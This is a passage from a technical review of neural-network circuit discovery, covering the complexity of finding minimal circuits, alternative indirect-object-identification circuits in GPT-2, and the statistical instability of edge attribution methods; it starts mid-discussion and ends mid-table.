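Only one of the four tests favours circuit 34, and by a small margin. Extreme values inside the circuit don't help tell the circuits apart, probably because tanh is nearly flat at those values and every circuit ends up in the same state. The failures in the last cell show that the boundary of a circuit "leaks", as the post says, but they are only a weak objection to these particular circuits, because any outside neuron that influences the output can overwhelm it at an extreme enough value.

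The fourth entry, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, finds a clearer winner. The experimenters combined a clean run with a corrupted run on a different input. They treated the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, and applied four tests:

- Sufficiency: copying the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run should restore the clean answer.
- Necessity: copying the circuit's corrupted activations into the clean run should destroy it.
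- Completeness: copying the environment's clean activations into the corrupted run should not restore it.
- Independence: copying the environment's corrupted activations into the clean run should not destroy it.

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Circuit 34 alone had the highest score for completeness, and also for independence.

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, but they gave different results, probably because patching holds the overwritten neurons fixed while the others recompute. In the sufficiency test, the circuit's neurons keep their activations from the clean run, which the rest of the network may have helped to produce. In the independence test, the circuit has to compute its own activations while it receives corrupted signals from outside. The Nobel example showed the same difference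 between restoring a behaviour and producing it alone.

The experimenters then went back to the different sets of edges that circuit 34 could have. Every variant they compared had the same score, although some were not subsets of one another. We should expect this if the tests overwrite the activations of neurons in the full network. Two variants with the same neurons require the same overwriting, so the choice of edges doesn't affect the score. The post suggests studying the weights instead of the activations. Patching single edges instead of whole neurons might also distinguish the variants.

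These results come from a network with four hidden neurons. The tests narrowed the choice to one set of neurons by ranking the circuits on how well they described the network. The lower-ranked circuits may still work, so someone who wanted to remove the behaviour would have to deal with them too.

### Why listing doesn't scale

With two hidden layers of ten neurons instead of three, the XOR network would have 130 edges and about 10^39 subsets of them, too many for any computer to test. A better algorithm might not need to test them all, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives strong reasons to doubt that one exists for the general problem.

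They studied multilayer perceptrons, treating neurons as the parts of a circuit and deleting everything outside it. Their results classify problems by how running time grows with network size. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square or cube of the network size. NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find how many solutions there are instead of whether there is one.

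| Task | Circuit must match the network on one given input | Circuit must match on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a working circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, thought to be harder still |
| Find a minimal circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
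| Count the working circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Count the minimal circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Counting only minimal circuits, rather than all working ones, therefore gives a more meaningful number, but one that is no easier to obtain in the worst case. Finding small circuits and counting circuits both remain hard even in networks with few layers. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size under any of the five kinds of approximation that the paper considers.

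These are worst-case results for networks with any weights. Trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also show that the version of the problem with one given input can be translated into SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula. Programs that solve SAT are often fast in practice despite its worst-case difficulty.

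Quasi-minimal circuits, which need only one part whose removal breaks them, are the tractable exception, because a binary search can find one. The search uses a sequence of circuits that starts with the empty circuit and adds the network's parts one at a time, in any order, until it reaches the full network. The empty circuit fails and the full network works, so somewhere in the sequence a working circuit must come right after a failing one. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that starts with a failing circuit and ends with a working one finds such a place, in about 20 tests for a network with a million parts. The working circuit found there breaks without the last part added, but all its other parts might be superfluous.

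Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed results of ACDC, which searches for circuits by removing one edge at a time. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the problems they prove are hard, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can be mistaken for minimal ones. This is also consistent with how much the circuits found by such searches vary when the task or settings change.

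Testing directly for redundancy is also hard. Deciding whether a network's answer stays the same no matter which k neurons are removed from a group is coNP-complete, about as hard as proving that an instance of an NP-complete problem has no solution. But the time grows exponentially only with the size of the group, not the size of the network, so Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons inside a language model.

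### Circuits with a proof of minimality

Proving that one circuit is minimal is more feasible than listing every working circuit. Hadad and colleagues do this with neural network verifiers, programs that prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a continuous region. To check a circuit, they join a copy of it to the full network and use the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. One version of the test covers all small changes to the input, and another covers all the activations that the parts outside the circuit could take when the network's input varies over a region.

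The kind of minimality a search can guarantee depends on its procedure and on the test for whether a circuit works. A single pass that removes each part if the circuit still works without it guarantees only that one of the circuits it passes through is quasi-minimal. Repeating the passes until no single part can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit. If adding parts never stops a circuit from passing the test, a single pass guarantees a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues call this condition, which also linked breaking sets to working circuits, monotonicity.

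Ordinary tests often violate monotonicity, but a test can be constructed that satisfies it. The circuit has to match the network for every input in a region and for every value that the parts outside the circuit could take on inputs from a region at least as large. Adding a part to the circuit then only lets that part take its proper value, and the circuit already had to match the network for that value. The proof also assumes that mixing activations from different inputs always gives a combination the network could produce by itself. This is a demanding assumption because, for instance, mixing can give two duplicate neurons different values, which never happens in normal operation.

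The stricter test also changes which circuits work. In the two-neuron network with a threshold of 0.5, {a} works under zero ablation, which sets b to 0. But the stricter test lets b take either of its normal values, so b may be on when the input is 0, and the network then wrongly outputs "yes". So neither {a} nor {b} passes, and {a, b} is the only working circuit at both thresholds. We therefore can't tell from a proof of minimality under this test whether the network would still work after losing a neuron.

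The proofs take a long time to compute. On a small MNIST network, a search that checked sampled inputs took 0.3 seconds and returned circuits of 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout a region of inputs. A search that proved agreement over the whole region took about ten minutes and returned circuits of 15.8 neurons on average. This search took about 50 minutes on a network that classifies the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, where the circuits were made of whole filters instead of neurons. Verifiers can't yet handle large language models.

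Hadad and colleagues can sometimes prove the strongest property, that no working circuit has fewer parts than the one they found. They collect small breaking sets, which they call blocking sets, and compute the smallest group of parts that includes at least one from each. Under monotonicity, no working circuit can be smaller than this group. In some runs, the circuit from the ordinary pass was exactly this size, so it was as small as possible. They looked only at breaking sets of up to three parts, so in other runs the smallest working circuit may be larger than this group.

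None of these guarantees rules out other minimal circuits. But once one minimal circuit is known, checking whether it is the only one is much easier than counting them all. The check removes each of the circuit's parts from the full network, one at a time. If the network still works without one of these parts, what remains contains a minimal circuit that lacks that part, so there are at least two minimal circuits. If every removal breaks the network, and the test is monotonic, every working circuit contains all of these parts, so the minimal circuit is unique. A circuit of 16 neurons would need 16 more tests.

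The second half of this argument requires monotonicity. In the six-node XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, {v1} is minimal and removing v1 breaks the full network, yet the network has four other minimal circuits. The first half holds without monotonicity, so an experimenter can use it on any network. It also gives a use to single removals, which seemed unhelpful in the last section. If removing one part of a minimal circuit has no effect on the full network, that circuit still needs the part, but another circuit must be able to do the job without it.

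"Certified" can also mean stable rather than minimal. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a discovery method will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. It runs the method on many random subsets of the data and abstains on components where the results don't agree clearly enough. This rules out spurious alternatives caused by small changes to the dataset, but a network could still have several working circuits even if the method returns the same one every time.

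Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover the whole family of minimal circuits without testing every subset. They train a program to propose sets of parts, and a verifier checks only whether each set works. Under monotonicity, every superset of a working set also works, so they reward each working proposal for the supersets it shares with no other working proposal in the batch. This gives some reward to every new minimal circuit and none to a proposal that merely adds parts to another success. Rewarding every success equally would favour padded circuits as much as minimal ones, and rewarding small size would favour the smallest circuit and neglect the other minimal ones.

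On logical problems with known answers, the method recovered most of the minimal sets, while methods that scored each proposal separately recovered at most a quarter. Tsui and colleagues also applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, where patching tests can violate monotonicity. Counting a set as working whenever any of its subsets works would restore monotonicity without changing the minimal circuits, but checking this would require searching the subsets again. They therefore count a circuit in the language model if removing any single part breaks it. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} in the six-node network would meet this condition, called local minimality.

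## Searching for alternative circuits in language models

Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, but finding one alternative is enough to show that a circuit isn't unique. Chen and colleagues searched for alternatives by finding one circuit, then repeating the search with a penalty on the edges in that circuit. Most of their experiments were on GPT-2 small. The results are good evidence that a trained language model can contain very different circuits for the same task, but weaker evidence that the model uses more than one of them.

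### Penalising edges that are already in use

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying search method, DiscoGP. Each edge e has an adjustable number l, which the sigmoid function σ turns into the probability σ(l) that the edge is on. At each training step, the method randomly switches every edge on or off with these probabilities and runs the network with only the active edges. It then adjusts the numbers, but not the network's weights, to reduce a loss, treating the switches as continuous so that it can compute gradients.

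Chen and colleagues added the last of the loss's four terms:

loss = fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ꜀ × completeness + λₒ × overlap

- Fidelity is −log p(y), summed over the prompts. Here y is the full network's answer and p(y) is the probability that the circuit gives to it.
- Sparsity is the average of σ(l) over all edges, which is the expected share of edges that are on.
- Completeness concerns the circuit's complement, meaning all the edges outside the circuit. It is the cross-entropy between the complement's answers and a uniform distribution. With two possible answers this equals −½ log p₁ − ½ log p₂, which is lowest when the complement gives each answer a probability of ½.
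- Overlap is the sum of σ(l) over the edges already in use, divided by the total number of edges.

The λ coefficients weight the terms of the loss. An edge that is certain to be on adds λₛ/32,500 to the loss if it is new and (λₛ + λₒ)/32,500 if an earlier circuit used it. The λₒ penalty discourages reuse but doesn't forbid it, so the search can still reuse an edge that lowers the other terms enough.

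For indirect object identification (IOI), Chen and colleagues count an answer as right if the circuit gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name, so random guessing would score 50%. They zero-ablate everything outside the circuit.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

The search found two IOI circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Run alone, each chose the right name on every test prompt. Of the 2,351 distinct edges in the two circuits, only 96 (4.1%) appear in both.

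Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from about 32,500 edges, would share on average

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges

for an overlap of 1.9%, so A and B share about twice as many edges as chance predicts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses a hypergeometric test to check whether circuits overlap more than random draws would. Here the standard deviation of random draws is about 6.5 edges, which puts 96 more than seven standard deviations above the average. The excess doesn't prove that A and B share a mechanism, though. Every circuit needs connected paths from input to output, so even unrelated circuits would probably share more than 46 edges.

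The researchers found similar pairs for other tasks. In two of these tasks, GPT-2 has to choose a pronoun that agrees in gender ("Margaret is describing herself", not "himself") or in number. In another, it has to make a noun agree with the word before it ("these eyes", not "these eye"). In the docstring task, it has to name the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. The table compares pairs from penalised searches with pairs that differ only in their random starting points.

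| Task | Overlap without penalty | Accuracies without penalty | Overlap with penalty | Accuracies with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 18.5% | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 100%, 100% |
| Pronoun gender | 21.0% | 97.3%, 97.3% | 6.2% | 96.0%, 95.3% |
| Pronoun number | 21.1% | 99.3%, 98.7% | 5.3% | 98.0%, 91.3% |
| Noun agreement | 22.8% | 99.2%, 99.2% | 5.8% | 100%, 96.2% |
| Docstring | 21.3% | 100%, 100% | 11.0% | 98.9%, 100% |

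The penalty reduced the overlap considerably but sometimes lowered accuracy by several points. Even without the penalty, about four-fifths of the edges in each pair belonged to only one of the two circuits.

It's hard to tell from an overlap of 20% whether two circuits do the same job. Yu and colleagues pruned individual weights as well as edges to find circuits for different grammatical tasks. The circuits for pronoun gender and pronoun number overlapped by 18%, and each overlapped with the noun-agreement circuit by 15–16%. Two unpenalised circuits for the same task overlap only slightly more.

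The two IOI circuits look much more alike in their components than in their edges. Circuit A uses 68% of the network's nodes and B uses 73%, with an overlap of 64%. Random selections of these sizes would overlap by about 54%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components, and less in which components they use. A and B are therefore "distinct mechanisms" only in a limited sense, since they are largely different wirings of the same heads and MLP blocks.

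### What twenty circuits share

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. On IOI with the penalty, the number of edges shared by all circuits found so far fell from 213 after two searches to 105 after three and 11 after all 20. Without the penalty, the corresponding numbers were 292, 128 and 20, so random starting points alone produce much of the variety among circuits.

The first two circuits in the penalised series overlap by 13%, about three times the 4.1% overlap between A and B. Neither A nor B belongs to this series, whose largest circuit has 1,134 edges. An overlap of 4.1% is therefore not typical of what one extra search produces.

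The researchers argue that if the task had a small privileged core, repeated searches should converge on it, whereas the set of edges common to every circuit keeps shrinking. But adding circuits can never enlarge that set, and it can never shrink the set of edges found in at least one circuit. The ratio of the first set to the second would fall even if the circuits had a lot in common.

Eleven edges appear in all 20 penalised circuits, which together cover only 7,382 edges. Twenty random circuits of the same average size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300. The searches therefore repeatedly select from a limited set of edges, despite the penalty.

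Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is also strict. In the word-copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the edges common to all five input conditions recovered 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. The edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest.

The pattern also appeared in Pythia-160M, where 20 penalised IOI circuits shared 39 of 11,470 edges. These circuits averaged 2,215 edges but only 80% accuracy, so they are less convincing as working circuits than those from GPT-2.

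### Results with other search methods

If only DiscoGP gave varying circuits, the variety might come from DiscoGP itself. Chen and colleagues therefore tested three other methods.

ACDC removes edges one at a time and considers the attention heads within a layer in numerical order. The numbering is arbitrary, so the researchers shuffled it and kept the threshold fixed. When they replaced the removed activations with activations from another prompt, the circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy, and 174 edges appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and 88% accuracy, and only 302 edges appeared in every run.

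Under the first ablation, about half of a typical circuit appears in every run, which looks like a substantial core. Under the second, only about 14% does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that the ablation helps determine what task the circuit has to perform.

To see how much of the original information replacement activations keep, Yu and colleagues compared the activations that pass along each edge of GPT-2 on an IOI prompt and on its corrupted version. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, compared with 0.597 when they replaced the prompt with an unrelated sentence. An edge that ACDC has "removed" by swapping in the corrupted activation may therefore still carry most of the original information. When Yu and colleagues set everything outside an ACDC circuit for IOI to zero, the circuit scored only 51.6%.

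Chen and colleagues tested edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all edges at once, by changing only the names in the IOI prompts. The method selected different edges, and the overlap fell as they let it keep more edges. They argue that a unique mechanism should not depend on whether the prompt mentions John or Bob. But the circuits performed poorly on the task, so they aren't good examples of rival working circuits, and the result is better evidence about the method's estimates than about GPT-2.

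The most informative test used Edge Pruning, which learns a mask much as DiscoGP does. Edge Pruning's original objective is to match the full network's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, measured by KL divergence. Chen and colleagues compared this with an objective that rewards only the right answer.

| Task and objective | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average accuracy |
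|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, right answer only | 320 | 35 | 644 | 0.064 | 98.7% |
| IOI, whole distribution | 499 | 226 | 787 | 0.340 | 97.0% |
| Docstring, right answer only | 1,749 | 329 | 3,241 | 0.109 | 99.8% |
| Docstring, whole distribution | 3,428 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 0.344 | 88.3% |

Matching the whole distribution raised the lowest overlap about fivefold for IOI and threefold for docstrings. The circuits were also larger, but their size explains little of the increase, because random circuits of these sizes would overlap by less than 0.06 in every row.

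### How much a circuit has to reproduce

The Edge Pruning results suggest that much of the variety in circuits arises because the scoring criterion is easy to meet. IOI is scored here only on which of two names ranks higher, which is one bit per prompt. A circuit could put nearly all its probability on "the" and still score 100%, as long as it ranked the correct name above the other.

Yu and colleagues defend the narrow criterion. They argue that a circuit for a task should preserve performance on that task, and that comparing outputs across the whole vocabulary penalises it for losing unrelated abilities. Chen and colleagues accordingly interpret the higher overlap as an illusion of stability, since the search has to keep edges that serve the network's general output as well as those that serve IOI.

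This reply is reasonable, because a circuit that matches GPT-2's full distribution after "John gave a drink to" has to predict that a name comes next, and any two circuits might need the same edges for that. The extra shared edges could have nothing to do with choosing between Mary and John. But they could also be part of how GPT-2 makes that choice, even if a circuit can do without them when it only has to rank the two names correctly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

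An objective between the two would help, such as matching the network's probabilities for the two names and ignoring other words. DiscoGP circuits might do fairly well on it, since Yu and colleagues measured KL divergence over only the possible answers and found 0.03 for their edge-only IOI circuit, compared with 0.73 for ACDC's. They didn't measure how much different circuits overlap under such an objective.

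### The three-edge circuit

The 11 edges common to all 20 IOI circuits score over 90% by themselves. Chen and colleagues searched these exhaustively for the smallest set that still did the task reasonably well, and found three edges that form a single path:

input → MLP block 0 → head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, with both numbers counted from 0. The path alone gives the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

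Chen and colleagues don't explain how such a small circuit does this, but its wiring suggests an answer. The second edge supplies only the head's value input, which determines what information the head moves. The head receives nothing at its query and key inputs, which determine which words it attends to, so it should attend equally to every word. Wang and colleagues identified this head, 10.7, as one of the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and the score of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

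If this is right, the circuit works by counting mentions, using a head that normally makes the correct answer less likely. The path would then be a sufficient circuit but a poor description of how the intact network predicts the name.

The researchers also removed the three edges from the full network, singly and together.

| Edges removed from the full network | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
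| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| First and second | 31.3% |
| First and third | 31.4% |
| Second and third | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable, and the single-edge removals support this for the full network. But they also write that removing any one edge "within the three-edge sheaf" leaves performance essentially unchanged. That can't be true when the circuit runs alone, because removing any of its edges cuts its only path from input to output, so its answer would no longer depend on the prompt.

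The results of removing pairs of edges are more puzzling. The accuracies follow the pattern of a network that needs any two of three parts, but these edges lie in series. Cutting one already blocks the path, so cutting a second can matter only through other routes. The last two edges are an input to head 10.7 and that head's direct connection to the output. Without the direct connection, the head can affect the answer only through the MLP block in its own layer and the components in the final layer. Removing the input as well then lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%, whereas removing the input alone lowers it by only 0.1 points.

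Chen and colleagues don't explain this interaction. A delicate balance among the last few components might produce it, but then the near-identical results for all three pairs would be surprising, because the first edge affects everything that reads from MLP block 0. The damaged network's accuracy of 31% is also below the 50% expected from guessing. It ranks the wrong name higher on about 69% of prompts, so something is reversing its answer. The measurement needs an explanation before other work relies on it much.

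The three edges seem important together, although no single one seems indispensable. Removing all three from the 20 circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers banned the three edges from the start, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%.

They reply that this is true only if we treat IOI as one task. Half of their prompts mention the repeated name first ("Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to"), and half mention it second. When they searched each half separately with the three edges banned, they found accurate circuits that used less than 3.5% of the network's edges.

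However, splitting the prompts also makes the task easier. The answer is always the second name in the sentence in the first half of the prompts, and always the first name in the other half. A circuit can therefore pick the right name by its position, without detecting that a name is repeated. The new circuits may do something different from the old ones, in which case they aren't alternatives for IOI as a whole.

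The three edges are among the 11 common edges, so all 20 circuits contain them. If we accept 86.7% accuracy, all 20 therefore contain the same working circuit and give no evidence of a second minimal one. If we require nearly 100%, the three-edge path isn't accurate enough, and different circuits may improve on it in different ways. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues write that the common edges may be "highly robust or essentially indispensable components", and that the extra edges may partly be noise.

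### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that, because a large network has so many circuits, some very different ones must have nearly the same effect on the output.

The argument first assumes that edges contribute additively. For any circuit C, the logits on a fixed set of prompts are

logits(C) = z + (sum of v over the edges in C) + remainder

where z is the same for every circuit, v is the contribution of one edge, and the remainder is small. Each v is a list of D numbers, with one for every logit on every prompt. The task of comparing circuits then becomes a subset-sum problem, in which one looks for two different sets of edges whose contributions have nearly equal sums.

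The next step is to divide the possible sums into bins. If no entry of v is larger than B in absolute value, the sum over s edges lies between −sB and sB in each of the D dimensions. With bins of width δ, the number of bins is at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more than K circuits with s edges, two of them must fall into the same bin, so their sums differ by at most δ in every dimension. If there are enough circuits, some bin must contain more than could all overlap heavily with one another, which guarantees a pair with low overlap.

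The last step assumes that the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by a margin of at least γ. If each of a circuit's logits differs from the full network's by less than γ/2, the right answer still has the highest logit, so the circuit gives the same answers as the network.

Each step is plausible under its assumptions, but together they prove less than they seem to. The result depends heavily on D. For example, ten edges give 252 circuits of five edges each. If we summarise each circuit's effect by one number (D = 1) and sort the numbers into 100 bins, at least two circuits must share a bin. With two numbers per circuit (D = 2), there are 10,000 bins, so no two circuits have to share one. Chen and colleagues describe the number of bins as polynomial in D, but by their own formula it grows exponentially.

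GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, so the logits for a single prompt require at least 2^50,257 bins. Its 32,500 edges have only 2^32,500 subsets, so the counting argument guarantees nothing, even for one prompt. If we record only the gap between the two names' logits, with 100 bins per prompt, there are enough circuits of 1,000 edges to guarantee that two of them match on about 970 prompts. If the two must also overlap by no more than 4%, the guarantee covers only about six prompts. Low-overlap pairs may well exist for many more prompts, as the experiments suggest, but the counting argument doesn't prove that they do.

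The additive assumption is also doubtful here because linear approximations are most reliable for small changes, and these circuits leave out about 97% of the edges. The proof also omits normalisation.

The most serious gap is between the second and third steps. Two circuits that share a bin are close to each other, but the margin argument requires each to be close to the full network. Two circuits that both give useless answers can also share a bin. Chen and colleagues assume closeness to the full network instead of deriving it. They prove only that if two low-overlap circuits have matching effects and both stay close enough to the full network, both are faithful. Experiments must still determine whether such circuits exist in GPT-2.

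### Finding a circuit or building one

A learned mask can also succeed without revealing anything the network had learned. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) shows this with untrained image classifiers. A search over subsets of their connections, with every weight left at its random initial value, found subnetworks that classified images well. One subnetwork of a randomly weighted ResNet-101 outperformed a much larger VGG-16 with learned weights.

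*Slot Machines* (2021) describes a general version of this idea, the strong lottery ticket conjecture, which holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained network with the same number of parameters. The random network doesn't use that subnetwork for anything. Searching for the subnetwork creates the ability by choosing which connections to keep, so the search is a form of training.

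The same could happen in GPT-2. Choosing 1,000 edges out of 32,500 takes about 6,400 bits, and the search makes this choice by training on the task. Two searches could therefore combine the network's parts into two different solutions, neither of which the intact network uses. The three-edge circuit may be an example, if it turns a negative name mover into a counter of mentions.

The comparison is limited for two reasons. The studies of untrained networks searched over individual weights, which allows far more freedom than searching over edges between whole heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2's components are also already trained, so a mask that rewires them still depends on what they learned.

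A control experiment could measure how much the mask contributes. *Break It Down* (2023) does this by repeating its mask training on randomly initialised models. If the masks had worked equally well there, the subnetworks' behaviour would not have depended on what the original models had learned. Chen and colleagues report no such control. If DiscoGP could find accurate IOI circuits in an untrained GPT-2, we would learn little about the trained model from their two circuits. If it could not, that would show that the circuits depend on trained components, but not that GPT-2 normally connects them in these ways.

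Chen and colleagues don't discuss the untrained networks, but they reject the idea that the variety is an accident of the search, because every run gave a sparse and accurate circuit. The lowest accuracy was 98.8% in the 20 penalised IOI runs and 82% in the runs for all tasks. This rules out that only a few lucky runs succeeded. It doesn't answer the objection that the search may build circuits rather than find them, because a search that could build them would also succeed every time.

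### Removing one circuit and leaving most of the other

The full network without circuit A scores 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, even though it still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges (93%). If B were an independent way of doing the task, we might expect the remaining network to do it too. Removing B instead of A gives 45.8%.

The low scores are partly a result of the search, because its completeness term works against finding independent alternatives. A circuit scores well on completeness when the rest of the model can't distinguish the two names, so it scores badly if it leaves a working alternative behind.

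Two things could explain how B can work alone but fail inside the complement of A. B may need some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or its remaining edges may still be able to do the task alone but suffer interference from the roughly 30,000 other edges in the complement. The three-edge experiments favour the first explanation, at least for the 20 circuits, whose accuracy fell to nearly 50% when they lost three of their common edges.

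Either way, B doesn't protect the network against the loss of A. Someone who wanted to stop GPT-2 from doing this task could delete A and ignore most of B. In this respect A and B differ from the name movers and their backups.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish their circuits from backups, but their reason is that all of their circuits are active in normal operation. The damage from removing each circuit is consistent with this, since it shows that the network relies on something in A and something in B. But it doesn't show that the network relies on two mechanisms, because both removals include the same 96 edges.

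They also say that their results don't invalidate circuit discovery, but that researchers should present a circuit as one valid realisation of the task among many rather than as the mechanism. That advice is sound even if some of the alternatives are the same core with different additions. Running B alone without the 96 shared edges would directly test whether they are. If B still chose the right name, GPT-2 would contain two circuits for the task with no edge in common.

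## Separating real alternatives from effects of the method

Two searches for the same circuit can give different results because they used different samples of prompts, because they used different methods, or because the network contains more than one working circuit. The search for low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small is not enough by itself to distinguish these explanations, because penalizing overlap produces different circuits whichever explanation is correct.

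Repeating a search on resampled prompts shows how much circuits differ by chance. Changing one setting while keeping the prompts fixed shows how much that setting matters. If two circuits differ by more than chance and settings can explain, the researcher has to check in the network that both work, then test whether one still works when the other is disabled.

### Noise from the sample of prompts

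Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. An edge's importance on one prompt is the change in output when the experimenter replaces the edge's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt. Circuit discovery requires the edge's average importance over every prompt the task covers, but a dataset gives only an estimate of this average.

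When computed exactly for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an edge's score typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the approximate scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so with 100 prompts, a standard deviation as large as the mean leaves an error of about 10% of the mean. That hardly matters for an edge far above the cut-off, but it can move a borderline edge to the other side.

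To see the effect on whole circuits, they used the bootstrap. This draws a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They reran the search on 100 such datasets with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input. They also ran the search on newly generated datasets. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a phrase like "The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

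| Task and model | Circuit error, bootstrap | Average overlap, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets | Average overlap, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 21% | 0.33 | 18% | 0.51 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 66% | 0.39 | 15% | 0.86 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 69% | 0.34 | 22% | 0.76 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 11% | 0.67 | 3% | 0.88 |
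| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 0.66 | 77% | 0.80 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 75% | 0.69 | 74% | 0.77 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 8% | 1.00 | 6% | 1.00 |

Several of these overlaps are little evidence for or against alternative circuits. In the Llama models, the bootstrap circuits for IOI disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of prompts, and those for agreement did so on three-quarters or more. Because these circuits don't work, their variety isn't evidence that there are several working ones. The perfect overlap for agreement in GPT-2 is trivial, because that circuit has only one edge.

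IOI in GPT-2 is a more informative example. The circuit has about 20 edges, and two 20-edge circuits that share 16 have an overlap of 0.67 (16 of 24 distinct edges). The choice of prompts alone could explain a difference this large between circuits published by two laboratories.

Méloux and colleagues take the higher overlap on new datasets as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. But the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset, so the two procedures should give similar results if the datasets are alike. The error for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B fell from 66% to 15%, which suggests that the datasets differed.

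In GPT-2, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters. The researchers conclude that the search was alternating between incompatible circuits, but a single borderline edge could also produce clusters if losing it disconnects other edges.

A stable result doesn't show that a circuit is unique, either. Take the network with two identical neurons, a and b, either of which is enough on its own. A search that always tests neuron a before b will remove a and then have to keep b. It returns {b} for every resample, with an overlap of 1, although {a} works equally well.

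### Changing the method but not the prompts

Méloux and colleagues also ran seven variants of EAP on the same prompts. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of the seven circuits had errors of 19–20%. One of these had 28 edges and another had 10, and their overlap was 0.086, so they shared only three edges. A third had 16 edges and an overlap of 0.57 with the 28-edge circuit, so all 16 were also in the larger circuit, which could just be the smaller one with unnecessary edges added.

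The scores may depend mainly on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network, and very little on the circuit, so even the pair with three shared edges may not be good evidence of alternatives. Five of the variants used the same ablation, and their circuits all had the same error and the same KL divergence to two digits, although they ranged from 10 to 23 edges. The two variants with other ablations had different scores. Running random circuits of the same size would show how much the score depends on the circuit.

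The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

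Sometimes two methods disagree because one of them has failed. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC on their word-copying task in the Pythia models. In the largest model, ACDC's circuits copied the right word on 88% of prompts, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size did so on 2%. The overlap between them was 0.28, but since only one method found a working circuit, the disagreement isn't evidence of an alternative circuit.

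### Components or neurons

Whether a circuit looks stable can depend on the choice of unit. Li and Subramani scored the nodes of five models on 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. They took the top 10% of nodes for each prompt as its circuit, and the nodes found in at least half of these prompt circuits as the task's circuit. "Reuse" is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

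They also measured how specific each circuit was to its task, using the specificity gap. This is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Unit and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
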